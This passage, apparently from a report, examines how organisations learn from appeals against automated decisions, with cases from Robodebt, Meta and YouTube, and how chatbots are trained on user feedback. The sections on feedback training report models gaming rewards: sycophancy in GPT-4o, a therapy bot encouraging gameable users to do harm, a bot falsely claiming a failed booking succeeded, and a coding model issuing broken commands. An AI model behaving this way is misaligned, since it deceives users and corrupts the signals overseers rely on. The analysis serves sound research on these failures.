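The experiment does not rule out every benefit of quality review. If a lawyer's note taught a judge to avoid an error in later cases, the judge's unchecked decisions would improve too, and comparing checked with unchecked drafts would miss the improvement. The Appeals Council wanted this kind of learning. But the veterans' study is a good reason to distrust an accuracy score when the people who produce it also benefit from a high one. A company that grades its own model using its own appeals has the same conflict of interest.

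### Robodebt

In Australia, tribunal members rejected a faulty rule hundreds of times while the government went on applying it. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department demanded money back unless the person could show that the reported figure was right.

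Suppose a student earned A$13,000 during ten fortnights of full-time work, then received benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year and truthfully reported no earnings. Her average income is 13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight, so the department would infer that she had concealed A$500 in each of the 16 fortnights, or A$8,000 in total. To disprove this, she might have needed payslips from several years earlier, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

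The software performed this calculation as designed, but the design did not comply with the law on how to calculate income. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. More accurate tax records or a better model would not have made averaging lawful.

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decided cases afresh. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times, a later public inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that such debts were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted the method. Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, put the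 number of rejections at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On either count, the tribunal rejected averaging in almost four-fifths of these cases. The inquiry also found that the 114 decisions accepting averaging had not considered the relevant law, so they were weak evidence that it was legal.

The department could have appealed against Carney's rulings or stopped averaging, but it did neither. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other claimants could not easily discover that it had already rejected the method. An appeal to the next level would have made the dispute public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

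Carney objected to the method itself, so if he was right about one debt, he was right about every debt that rested on averaging alone. It therefore mattered little that these 431 cases were a tiny share of a scheme that caused hardship to hundreds of thousands of people, or that the people who appealed were surely unrepresentative. A single well-reasoned ruling can expose an unlawful rule, but only if somebody reads the reasons. A clerk who saw only that a claimant had won after producing old payslips might have recorded the case as "new facts supplied" and concluded that the system was working.

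Another safeguard failed in April 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. This was more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

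### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bringing them to senior officials. It also called for the publication of significant first-level decisions, independent expert access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and a body with power to audit those automated decisions.

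A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), from the following month, lists the publication of significant decisions as implemented. It lists as ongoing the system for alerting senior officials at Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services. Work on a legal framework for automated decisions and on the auditing body was also unfinished.

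The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined whether four agencies were learning from the tribunal. Services Australia now checks each incoming decision for wider implications, can search outcomes by keyword and sends the Department of Social Services every decision that changes or sets aside one of its own. But none of the agencies put much effort into analysing cases that settled before a ruling. Services Australia settles 81% of the second-level cases in which it has a lawyer. As with goodwill reversals, it can learn from these settlements only if it records why it agreed to them.

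An agency may also read the rulings and not follow them. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating a different group of old debts. Two months later the department announced that it would continue its reviews under its own interpretation of the law. If a department has good grounds to think a tribunal is mistaken, it can appeal and let a court decide. The Federal Court said in 2021 that the government should have done this over Robodebt.

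### From an Armenian meme to a new appeal form

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a post, but it can only recommend changes to rules and systems. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) describes what resulted from one recommendation. A Facebook user in the United States had posted a meme in a comment. It showed a character with a Turkish flag for a face struggling to choose between two buttons, labelled with the claims that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians had deserved it. Meta removed the comment as hate speech. The Board overturned the removal in 2021, and a majority found that the user was condemning hatred or raising awareness of it, which the rules allowed.

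The dispute led to two repairs. Meta expanded its published rules to explain that it may allow satire that would otherwise break them. It also agreed to collect information it had lacked about what the user meant. People have been able to add context to their appeals on Facebook since August 2023 and on Instagram since November 2023. The option covers every policy, not just the one on hate speech. Meta received more than 7.3 million appeals on the two platforms in February 2024.

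Meta took more than two years to introduce the new form, and introducing it does not prove that decisions improved. Meta could test this by giving reviewers the same appeals with and without the user's explanation and comparing their decisions with those of an expert panel. The European Commission has provisionally found that Meta still makes it difficult for users to back up their appeals, which suggests that a text box may not be enough.

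### Why organisations prefer to fix the single case

Correcting one case is usually the cheapest repair, and it lets an organisation avoid admitting that anyone else was harmed. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 public disputes over AI and identifies six ways organisations resist challenges. They deny responsibility, play down the harm, restrict who may challenge them, defend the algorithm, keep its workings secret, or make small concessions and delay the rest.

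Several of these tactics involve choosing a convenient diagnosis. In Arkansas, officials adjusted home-care hours for individual plaintiffs while resisting a wider audit of the algorithm that had cut them. In Detroit, after a faulty facial recognition match led to a false accusation against a pregnant woman, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". He may have been partly right, and Pi and colleagues accept that such explanations are sometimes valid. But an organisation that chose the software and also decides what went wrong has a reason to blame the employee.

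Even a court order may not produce a repair. Idaho claimed that the formula behind its disability care budgets was a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest their budget cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. Fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully replaced it. By contrast, the British government abandoned its algorithm for A-level grades in 2020, the same year students protested. The harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and the government had another way to award grades.

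Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes, many of them covered in the news, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often organisations quietly fix a rule after a complaint. The cases do support having someone outside the team that built or bought the system diagnose the fault. That person should state which of the four repairs is needed and how many other people the fault affected.

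### Revising a language model's principles case by case

A disputed answer can expose a fault in the wording of the principles that developers write for a language model's behaviour. Suppose a principle forbids any discussion of dangerous drug doses, and a chatbot refuses to tell a carer how much paracetamol is too much. A panel rules that it should have answered. Training the model to answer this question while keeping the principle would create a contradiction, as with the back pay in the rent example. The developer should first rewrite the principle, perhaps to allow information that helps people avoid an overdose.

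The developer can then test the new wording against decided cases. Suppose the old principle gives the panel's answer in 188 of 200 cases, and a revision corrects ten of the other twelve but reverses three that were right before. The total rises to 195, but the three new conflicts still have to be resolved. The panel may decide that its earlier rulings in those cases were mistaken, or the developer may have to narrow the change. Courts face a similar choice when a new ruling conflicts with precedent.

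In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues propose a way to assemble such cases. They suggest collecting questions that people might ask an AI system and asking experts which details should affect the answer. A language model then generates variations on the questions, and members of the public judge them. The judged cases could serve as precedents alongside a written set of principles.

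OpenAI tried a related exercise in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to contentious prompts, then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It revised some passages where the two disagreed. But the prompts were chosen for the exercise, and no participant was appealing against an answer that had affected them. To build a collection from actual disputes, a developer would have to let users challenge a chatbot's answer, have someone independent rule on it, and publish the reasons in enough detail for others to argue that their own case is different.

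## Training a model on contested outcomes and user feedback

An organisation that has decided to correct its model has to choose how much to change. It can use past appeals to test the model, to adjust how it acts on the model's scores, or to retrain the model on the reviewers' answers. For language models, most of the evidence comes from training on likes and thumbs-up, because chatbot companies collect huge numbers of reactions and seldom hold formal appeals.

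### Adjusting a classifier without retraining it

Testing is the use of appeals that takes the least work. Engineers can run each new version of a classifier on cases where reviewers overturned the original decision and check whether it repeats the mistakes. The results don't measure how often the classifier is wrong overall, since the cases come only from people who appealed, but engineers can use them to avoid releasing an update that brings back an old error.

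If reviewers keep reversing removals, a platform can also raise the score at which its software acts, but the software will then miss more violations. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, ClueBot NG, a program that reverts vandalism on the site, catches about 55% of vandalism when its operators let it misjudge 0.25% of good edits, and about 40% at 0.1%, the stricter limit they later adopted. Among 95,000 good edits and 5,000 acts of vandalism, the stricter limit would spare about 140 good edits and let through another 750 acts of vandalism. Complaints would reveal the good edits the bot reverted, but not the vandalism it missed. The operators measured both kinds of error on a random sample of edits, each reviewed by at least two people.

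Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to match observed rates. Suppose a platform removed 1,000 posts that scored about 0.9, so about 90% of them should have broken the rules. If reviewers check a random 200 and find that 160 did, engineers can convert 0.9 to 0.8 without changing how posts are ranked. If the engineers relied on appeals instead, and reviewers had overturned 30 of 50 appealed removals, they would convert 0.9 to 0.4 and might stop removing posts that mostly do break the rules.

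These adjustments can't teach a classifier to make new distinctions. If it gives breast cancer awareness posts the same high scores as forbidden nudity, no threshold will separate them, and the classifier needs to be trained on labelled examples of both.

### Retraining on reversals alone

Suppose an insurer's model receives the same few billing codes for each of 1,000 requests and denies them all. A doctor who read the full files would approve 200. Of those 200 patients, 40 appeal and win. Of the 800 whose denials were correct, 20 appeal and lose. Doctors then review a random 94 of the 940 denials that nobody appealed and find that 16 were wrong.

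| Training data | "Approve" labels | "Deny" labels | Share of "approve" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned denials only | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| All appeals | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| All appeals and the audit | 56 | 98 | 36% |
| The same, with each audited case counted ten times | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The model can't tell these requests apart, so training moves its estimate towards the share of "approve" labels. If it learned only from reversals, it would approve all 1,000 requests, 800 of them wrongly. Adding the lost appeals doesn't help enough, because patients with wrongful denials appealed eight times as often as the others. Only the last row gives the right answer, because each audited case there represents the ten that the insurer drew it from. Propensity weights could also correct the estimate without an audit, but only if the insurer already knew how much more often the wrongly denied patients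 appealed. A real training run would start from an existing model and include many other examples, so the shift towards approval would be smaller.

All four rows leave out wrongful approvals, so part of the audit has to cover approved requests as well.

The insurer should also keep some labelled cases out of training to test the new model on cases it hasn't seen. It should separate them by incident, because a classifier trained on one copy of the Colombian cartoon will easily recognise another. It should also separate them by date. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's chatbot characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues found that a reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time on that batch but only 57.2% on October's, where guessing would score 50%.

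Test cases should have more reviewers than training cases. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers. When they tested a reward model on one annotator's labels, training appeared to raise its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Training on single labels worked about as well as training on unanimous ones. However, the annotators were judging how engaging the answers were, and the researchers warn that factual questions may need stricter agreement.

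### What YouTube has published

YouTube is the clearest published example of a platform training a classifier on appeals. Its software decides which videos are suitable for advertising. A creator whose video gets a yellow icon, meaning limited or no ads, can ask a specialist to review it. According to Google's *How advertiser-friendly monetization reviews work*, "millions of manual reviews from appeals" help train the software, which compares the reviewers' decisions with its own. The page gives no figures for how much this has improved accuracy.

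In October 2017 YouTube released a version of the classifier trained on more than one million human reviews, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Tweaks Monetization Algorithm*. *Youtube new demonetization algorithm rollout false positive* (2017) reports that the reviews covered nearly three months and began after YouTube introduced manual appeals that August. YouTube also applied the new version to old videos, so creators who had never appealed could regain advertising.

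Reports differ on what the update achieved. MediaPost wrote that YouTube expected 30% fewer videos to be wrongly classified as ineligible, whereas Tubefilter's *YouTube Says New Technology Will Result In 30% Fewer Videos Being Deemed* (2017) described 30% fewer videos flagged. YouTube could have reduced flags by 30% by raising the threshold for flagging, without getting better at telling suitable videos from unsuitable ones. Neither report gives the number of unsuitable videos that gained advertising, which would be needed to rule this out.

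YouTube is experimenting with a second review of every new video that gets a yellow icon, whether or not the creator asks for one, according to YouTube's *Understanding additional reviews for monetization*. Labels from these reviews wouldn't depend on who appeals. But the second reviewer may not be human, in which case the label could repeat the original mistake. Videos that pass the first check also don't get the extra review.

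Comparable accounts from public agencies and insurers are hard to find. The US Social Security Administration used its appeal data to train judges. Meta describes labelling new samples of a classifier's decisions when appeals suggest a problem.

### Reusing decided cases without retraining

Decided cases can also influence new decisions without changes to the model. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes CaseLaw, a content moderation system that searches a library of past cases and counts the label of each sufficiently similar case as a vote on a new post. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases. Moderators now audit samples of later decisions. When the policy changes, they relabel the affected cases, whereas a classifier would need retraining.

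Reversals are harder to reuse because they often depend on steps the reviewer took. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) studied sellers' appeals on a large shopping platform, where a second reviewer often overturned a rejection after checking an invoice or a supplier database that the first reviewer had not checked. When asked to predict the second reviewer's decision from the original file alone, language models tended to invent a justification, such as that the supplier's documents appeared authentic.

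Simply showing a language model similar past cases lowered its agreement with the second reviewers from 70.8% to 63.0%. Du and colleagues then built a system that records which checks settled each past case and can ask for missing evidence instead of ruling. Its agreement rate was 95.8%. The test used fewer than 30 cases, so the earlier drop amounts to about two cases. The first four weeks of live use are better evidence. The system agreed with the human reviewer in 132 of 136 appeals and never recommended reinstating a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked.

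### Turning a verdict into a training signal

A ruling on a chatbot's answer may be no more than a yes or no. Suppose a panel decides that the chatbot should have answered the carer's question about paracetamol. To train a reward model on such rulings, the developer has it give each answer a score r, and converts the score into a probability that a panel would accept the answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

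Let s be 1 if the panel accepted the answer and 0 if it didn't. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss:

−[s × ln P + (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)]

If the chatbot's refusal scores 2, P is 88%, and the panel's rejection gives a loss of 2.13. Lowering the score to −1 reduces P to 27% and the loss to 0.31.

Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, which is more informative than judging one answer alone. The loss is then −ln P, with r replaced by the preferred answer's score minus the other's, so anything that changes both scores by the same amount cancels out. A panel could also supply a pair by approving a corrected version of an answer it rejected.

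The lack of pairs may matter less than it seems. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta kept one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons and marked it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on pairs. The gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples, roughly ten times the number of decisions Appeals Centre Europe issued in a year.

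The developer next trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting from the original model:

reward = r − β × KL

KL measures how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model is most reliable for answers like those it was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model's scores can keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, especially if the model was trained on limited data. A reward model trained on a few thousand appeals would be prone to this problem, which is called reward hacking.

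In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers deliberately planted a flaw in the reward by adding a bonus whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". Models that reason before answering exploited the bonus sooner than models that don't, but both kinds ended up using the word almost as much as they could.

Direct methods don't need a reward model. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs and is much easier to implement. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) accepts single answers marked good or bad, so it could use a panel's verdict without changes.

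Both routes discard the panel's reasons. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes a way to keep them by training the model to write the answer that would receive a given piece of written feedback, then asking it for answers that would receive praise. A model can still game a reward based on written feedback. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for making the same criticisms as human reviewers. The model produced far too many criticisms, which raised its chance of matching the human ones. Under a stricter measure, it eventually repeated identical criticisms.

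### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

There seem to be no published results from training a chatbot on reviewed appeals. The closest large-scale evidence is the main experiment by Han and colleagues, who used the heart emoji that people can attach to Meta AI chatbot replies. About 0.1% of replies received one. They assembled a million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

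The reward model was unreliable in other respects. The researchers labelled every reply without a heart as 0, although many people who like a reply presumably don't send one. Methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data are designed to avoid this mistake. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send hearts to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering out such examples barely helped. The model also couldn't reliably tell factual answers from false ones.

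Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's language model. In all three, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but they varied the weight on hearts. Reward models trained on annotators' comparisons scored helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
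|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

(The figures for helpfulness, safety violations and wrongful refusals come from fixed sets of test prompts.)

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. Safety violations rose at both weights, and the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher weight, although the paper's summary describes the gains as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety.

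The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to send a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. At the higher weight, the chatbot overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and when one person typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

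Han and colleagues added the helpfulness score and the predicted hearts score together, so a large enough gain in hearts could make up for a less helpful answer. They suggest instead rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

### Why Meta kept reactions out of the main reward

Nie and colleagues tried five signals from people who chatted with Meta's AI characters: whether they continued the conversation, gave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or wrote a comment. They judged models trained to predict these signals unsuitable for direct optimisation, and described four biases that would leave them open to reward hacking.

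People often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer instead of giving it to an early clarifying question, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. They also tended to react at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, which rewarded flattery. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well based on the use alone, regardless of the answer's quality. Predictors also relied too heavily on how satisfied the person had seemed earlier in the conversation. The report gives no measurements of these biases, though the second is consistent with the goodbyes in the earlier experiment.

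Meta still used predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation to help select answers for a training set, but annotators' comparisons supplied the main reward. These comparisons could also mislead. A reward model built on conversations with real users gave version 12 of the chatbot a preference rate of 70.7% over its predecessor, while one built on internal conversations gave it only 43.7%. When Meta tested version 12 on real users, the share of people who engaged with the chatbots hardly changed, but those people engaged 2.9% less. The team now aims for a preference rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

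A developer who trains on appeals could look for the same warning sign by training one reward model on appeals and another on random audits. If the first scores a new version of the chatbot much higher than the old one and the second doesn't, the chatbot is probably adapting to the people who appeal.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the ratings may not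 have been the main cause.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

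The user test was very unlikely to catch the problem, because people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training will probably also prefer the flattering version when they try it. An organisation that trains a model on appeals and then judges it by its appeal rate would be likely to miss problems for a similar reason.

### Targeting the people who can be manipulated

The GPT-4o problem was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated a failure that would be much harder to see in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used KTO to repeatedly train a small language model, which already had safety training, on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models.

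In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Most gave good feedback when the chatbot gave sound advice, but some, whom the researchers call gameable, gave good feedback when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed those hints.

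In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they gave bad feedback if the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Two remedies helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting very little. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change, and when 2% of users were gameable, they showed no difference from the original model.

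The experiment used small models and simulated user feedback, some of which the researchers concede is unrealistic. The main result requires only that a few people reward answers that harm them, which is easy to believe, but the experiment can't show how quickly a commercial chatbot would learn to identify those people.

### Newer results from a coding assistant

Feedback tied to the outcome of a task might be harder to game than a heart reaction. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on how programmers respond to the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test on users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

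Composer still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. The reward also depended partly on the model's edits, so the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Meta's thumbs-up predictor, by contrast, was biased against clarifying questions.

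An appeals process could create the same loophole as the discarded commands. If a developer drops every appeal that ends without a ruling, a chatbot may score better by giving answers too vague for a panel to judge. Appeals closed without a ruling shouldn't count as errors, but the developer should check whether they become more common after training.

### What review would change

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on reactions and another on reviewed appeals, so what follows is inference from the studies above.

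Review should remove much of the reward for flattery. A panel has to apply a rule and give reasons, and compliments aimed at the user are unlikely to sway it. It can uphold a justified refusal that the user disliked, so that the complaint becomes evidence that the refusal was right. If it can see that the booking tool failed, it will rule against the chatbot even if the customer was pleased at first. But reviewers can be misled too. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which training on annotators' approval led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

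Review doesn't help with conversations that nobody appeals. The simulated users who wanted encouragement to take drugs got it and were satisfied. If the chatbot talked a customer out of a trip, the customer wouldn't know that it had failed, so would have nothing to contest.

Training on appeals could even make such cases more common. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers, and people appeal 2% of them and always win, producing 20 reversals. Halving the number of wrong answers would reduce the reversals to 10. If the chatbot instead became so reassuring that people appealed only 0.5% of its wrong answers, there would be 5 reversals, with as many errors as before. A reward that only penalised reversals would favour the reassuring version. Propensity weights based on the old appeal rate wouldn't correct for this, because training would have changed how often people appeal.

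Review also would not make the people who appeal representative. For example, emotional support featured far more in the Reddit complaints about the loss of GPT-4o than in ordinary ChatGPT use. Even if a panel ruled correctly on every such complaint, the resulting training data would still give too much weight to the most attached users.

To learn about satisfied users, a developer would have to pay reviewers to read randomly chosen conversations, including some that ended with a heart. In a sample of 500 from a population like the simulated one, about ten conversations would involve the 2% of users who could be manipulated. Reviewers would have a good chance of noticing the encouragement if they read the full conversations, but almost no chance from the ratings alone.

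## Manipulated appeal records and how to check that a correction worked

After an organisation corrects a model, appeal figures can change even if the model keeps making the same mistakes, because appellants and the organisation itself can both affect them. Some do so deliberately, while others only want to write a clearer letter or shorten a queue, which can change the figures just as much. These changes can mislead the organisation, which will naturally use the next round of appeals to check whether the correction worked.

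### Appeals written with AI

Chatbots have made it easier to write a complaint that persuades a company. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1.13 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share that detection software rated as almost certainly AI-written rose from near zero to 9.8% by March 2024. Companies granted some form of relief in 49.3% of those cases, compared with 39.9% of complaints that appeared to be human-written.

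People who use chatbots may differ from people who don't, so the researchers also used local differences in internet access and in the share of residents who speak another language at home, both of which predict chatbot use. This method gave a smaller effect of 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). It works only if neither characteristic affects companies' responses in some other way, and the researchers found no significant link between the characteristics and the responses in the period before ChatGPT. In three further experiments, 1,010 people acting as complaint handlers were more likely to grant relief when AI had improved the writing without changing the facts.

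Two customers with identical cases can therefore get different labels, and an overturn rate can rise because the letters improved. Better letters may also correct an older bias. Shin and colleagues estimate that the people who used chatbots would have been less likely than average to get relief without them, so some of the extra successes may be valid claims that handlers used to miss.

Wording can also affect the decisions of software that reviews complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite complaints from the same database in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, while keeping every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. On average, no style gained or lost more than half a percentage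 point, and changes to the facts affected decisions at least 49 times as much. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style first removed about 90% of the education and class gaps in one system, but it reversed two gaps in another and did not make individual decisions more stable. An organisation that uses a model to review appeals could run it on several rewordings of each appeal and exclude from training any appeal for which the model's decision changes.

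Start-ups now write health insurance appeals for patients. They include Counterforce Health, profiled in Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025), and Claimable, which charges $50 for a letter with medical and legal arguments. Claimable reports a 75% success rate, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. That rate doesn't show that the letters help, because Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 80.7% of appealed denials in 2024.

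These services could still change the records a great deal, because so few people appeal. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that fewer than 1% of patients contest denied claims. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims and receives 800 appeals, and a service that covers a few chronic illnesses then files another 800. At least half of all appeals would now concern those illnesses, and an engineer could mistake this for a new fault in the model.

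Public bodies report similar surges. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in requests to a government service. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Some German social courts, for example, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The collection can't establish how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

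Many of the new complaints are poor. Park's *AI-generated complaints create new headaches for insurers* (2026) reports that Korean insurers receive some that cite laws that do not exist. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. But the same ombudsman thinks AI can help vulnerable and neurodivergent people explain their complaints, and Ombudsman Western Australia makes the same point in *AI in complaints* (2026). Complaints to the European Ombudsman (2026) rose from 2,264 to 3,490 in a year, and the office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest it to people who need help. Some of those people would probably never have complained before, so the records now cover errors that used to stay hidden.

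Chatbots that raise appeal rates also make old propensity weights wrong. If chatbots doubled the appeal rate among patients living alone, an insurer that kept its old weights would count twice as many wrongful denials in that group as there were.

### Coordinated appeals

Most people behind these surges act in good faith. Schmitz and colleagues also found a few organised campaigns, including mass challenges to voters' registrations in the United States and claims for disability benefits in Brazil that used AI-generated medical certificates.

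A campaign of mass appeals can corrupt training labels even if reviewers make mistakes at their usual rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 appeals, human reviewers caught 80% of the platform's errors and mistakenly reversed 5% of its correct decisions. That produced 160 correct reversals and 40 false ones. Suppose a group files 10,000 more appeals, all against correct removals. At the same 5% error rate, reviewers add 500 false reversals. The share of reversals that are correct falls from 80% to 23%. The overturn rate also falls, from 20% to 6.4%, so the platform might think its moderation had improved.

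EU platforms must stop processing complaints from people who keep filing unfounded ones, but a campaign can spread its appeals over thousands of accounts. It works better to have a second reviewer, who doesn't know the first reviewer's answer, confirm each reversal before it becomes a label. If both reviewers have the same error rates, 128 true reversals and 27 false ones remain. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful when a campaign uses an argument that many reviewers find plausible.

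A platform shouldn't discard appeals just because they arrive in bulk. Nearly all the users who appealed over the Colombian cartoon won, and their appeals would have looked much alike. The platform should instead group appeals by wording, content and filer, examine a sample from each group, and limit how much any one group contributes to training.

### Fewer appeals, same mistakes

An operator can reduce its recorded errors without making its decisions more accurate. If it adds steps to the appeal form, fewer people finish it. If it shortens the deadline, people who are ill or waiting for documents miss it. If it makes its notices vaguer, fewer people realise that something has gone wrong. It can also reverse decisions informally, which gives people a remedy but keeps the reversals out of the appeal statistics.

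The last of these can happen without any plan to hide errors. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at the Argentine financial company Belo, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Belo complained on X that a Google form was the only way to appeal, Tom's Hardware reported, and Anthropic restored the accounts. Unless staff recorded a case like this as a successful appeal, it would not appear in the count.

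Operators often have an honest reason to add steps, since they can't keep up with submissions. Governments added steps in 14 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses. Some British public bodies now limit the length of complaints or require a fixed template, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which summarised a Guardian report in November 2026. Ireland's Data Protection Commission only advises people to "submit something short and to the point", according to *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026).

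Barriers of this kind are quick to introduce and usually reduce demand. But Schmitz and colleagues warn that the barriers disproportionately deter poorer people, those with weak digital skills and other vulnerable people. An organisation that adds barriers may therefore lose appeals from the people its records already under-represent.

### The AppealMod experiment

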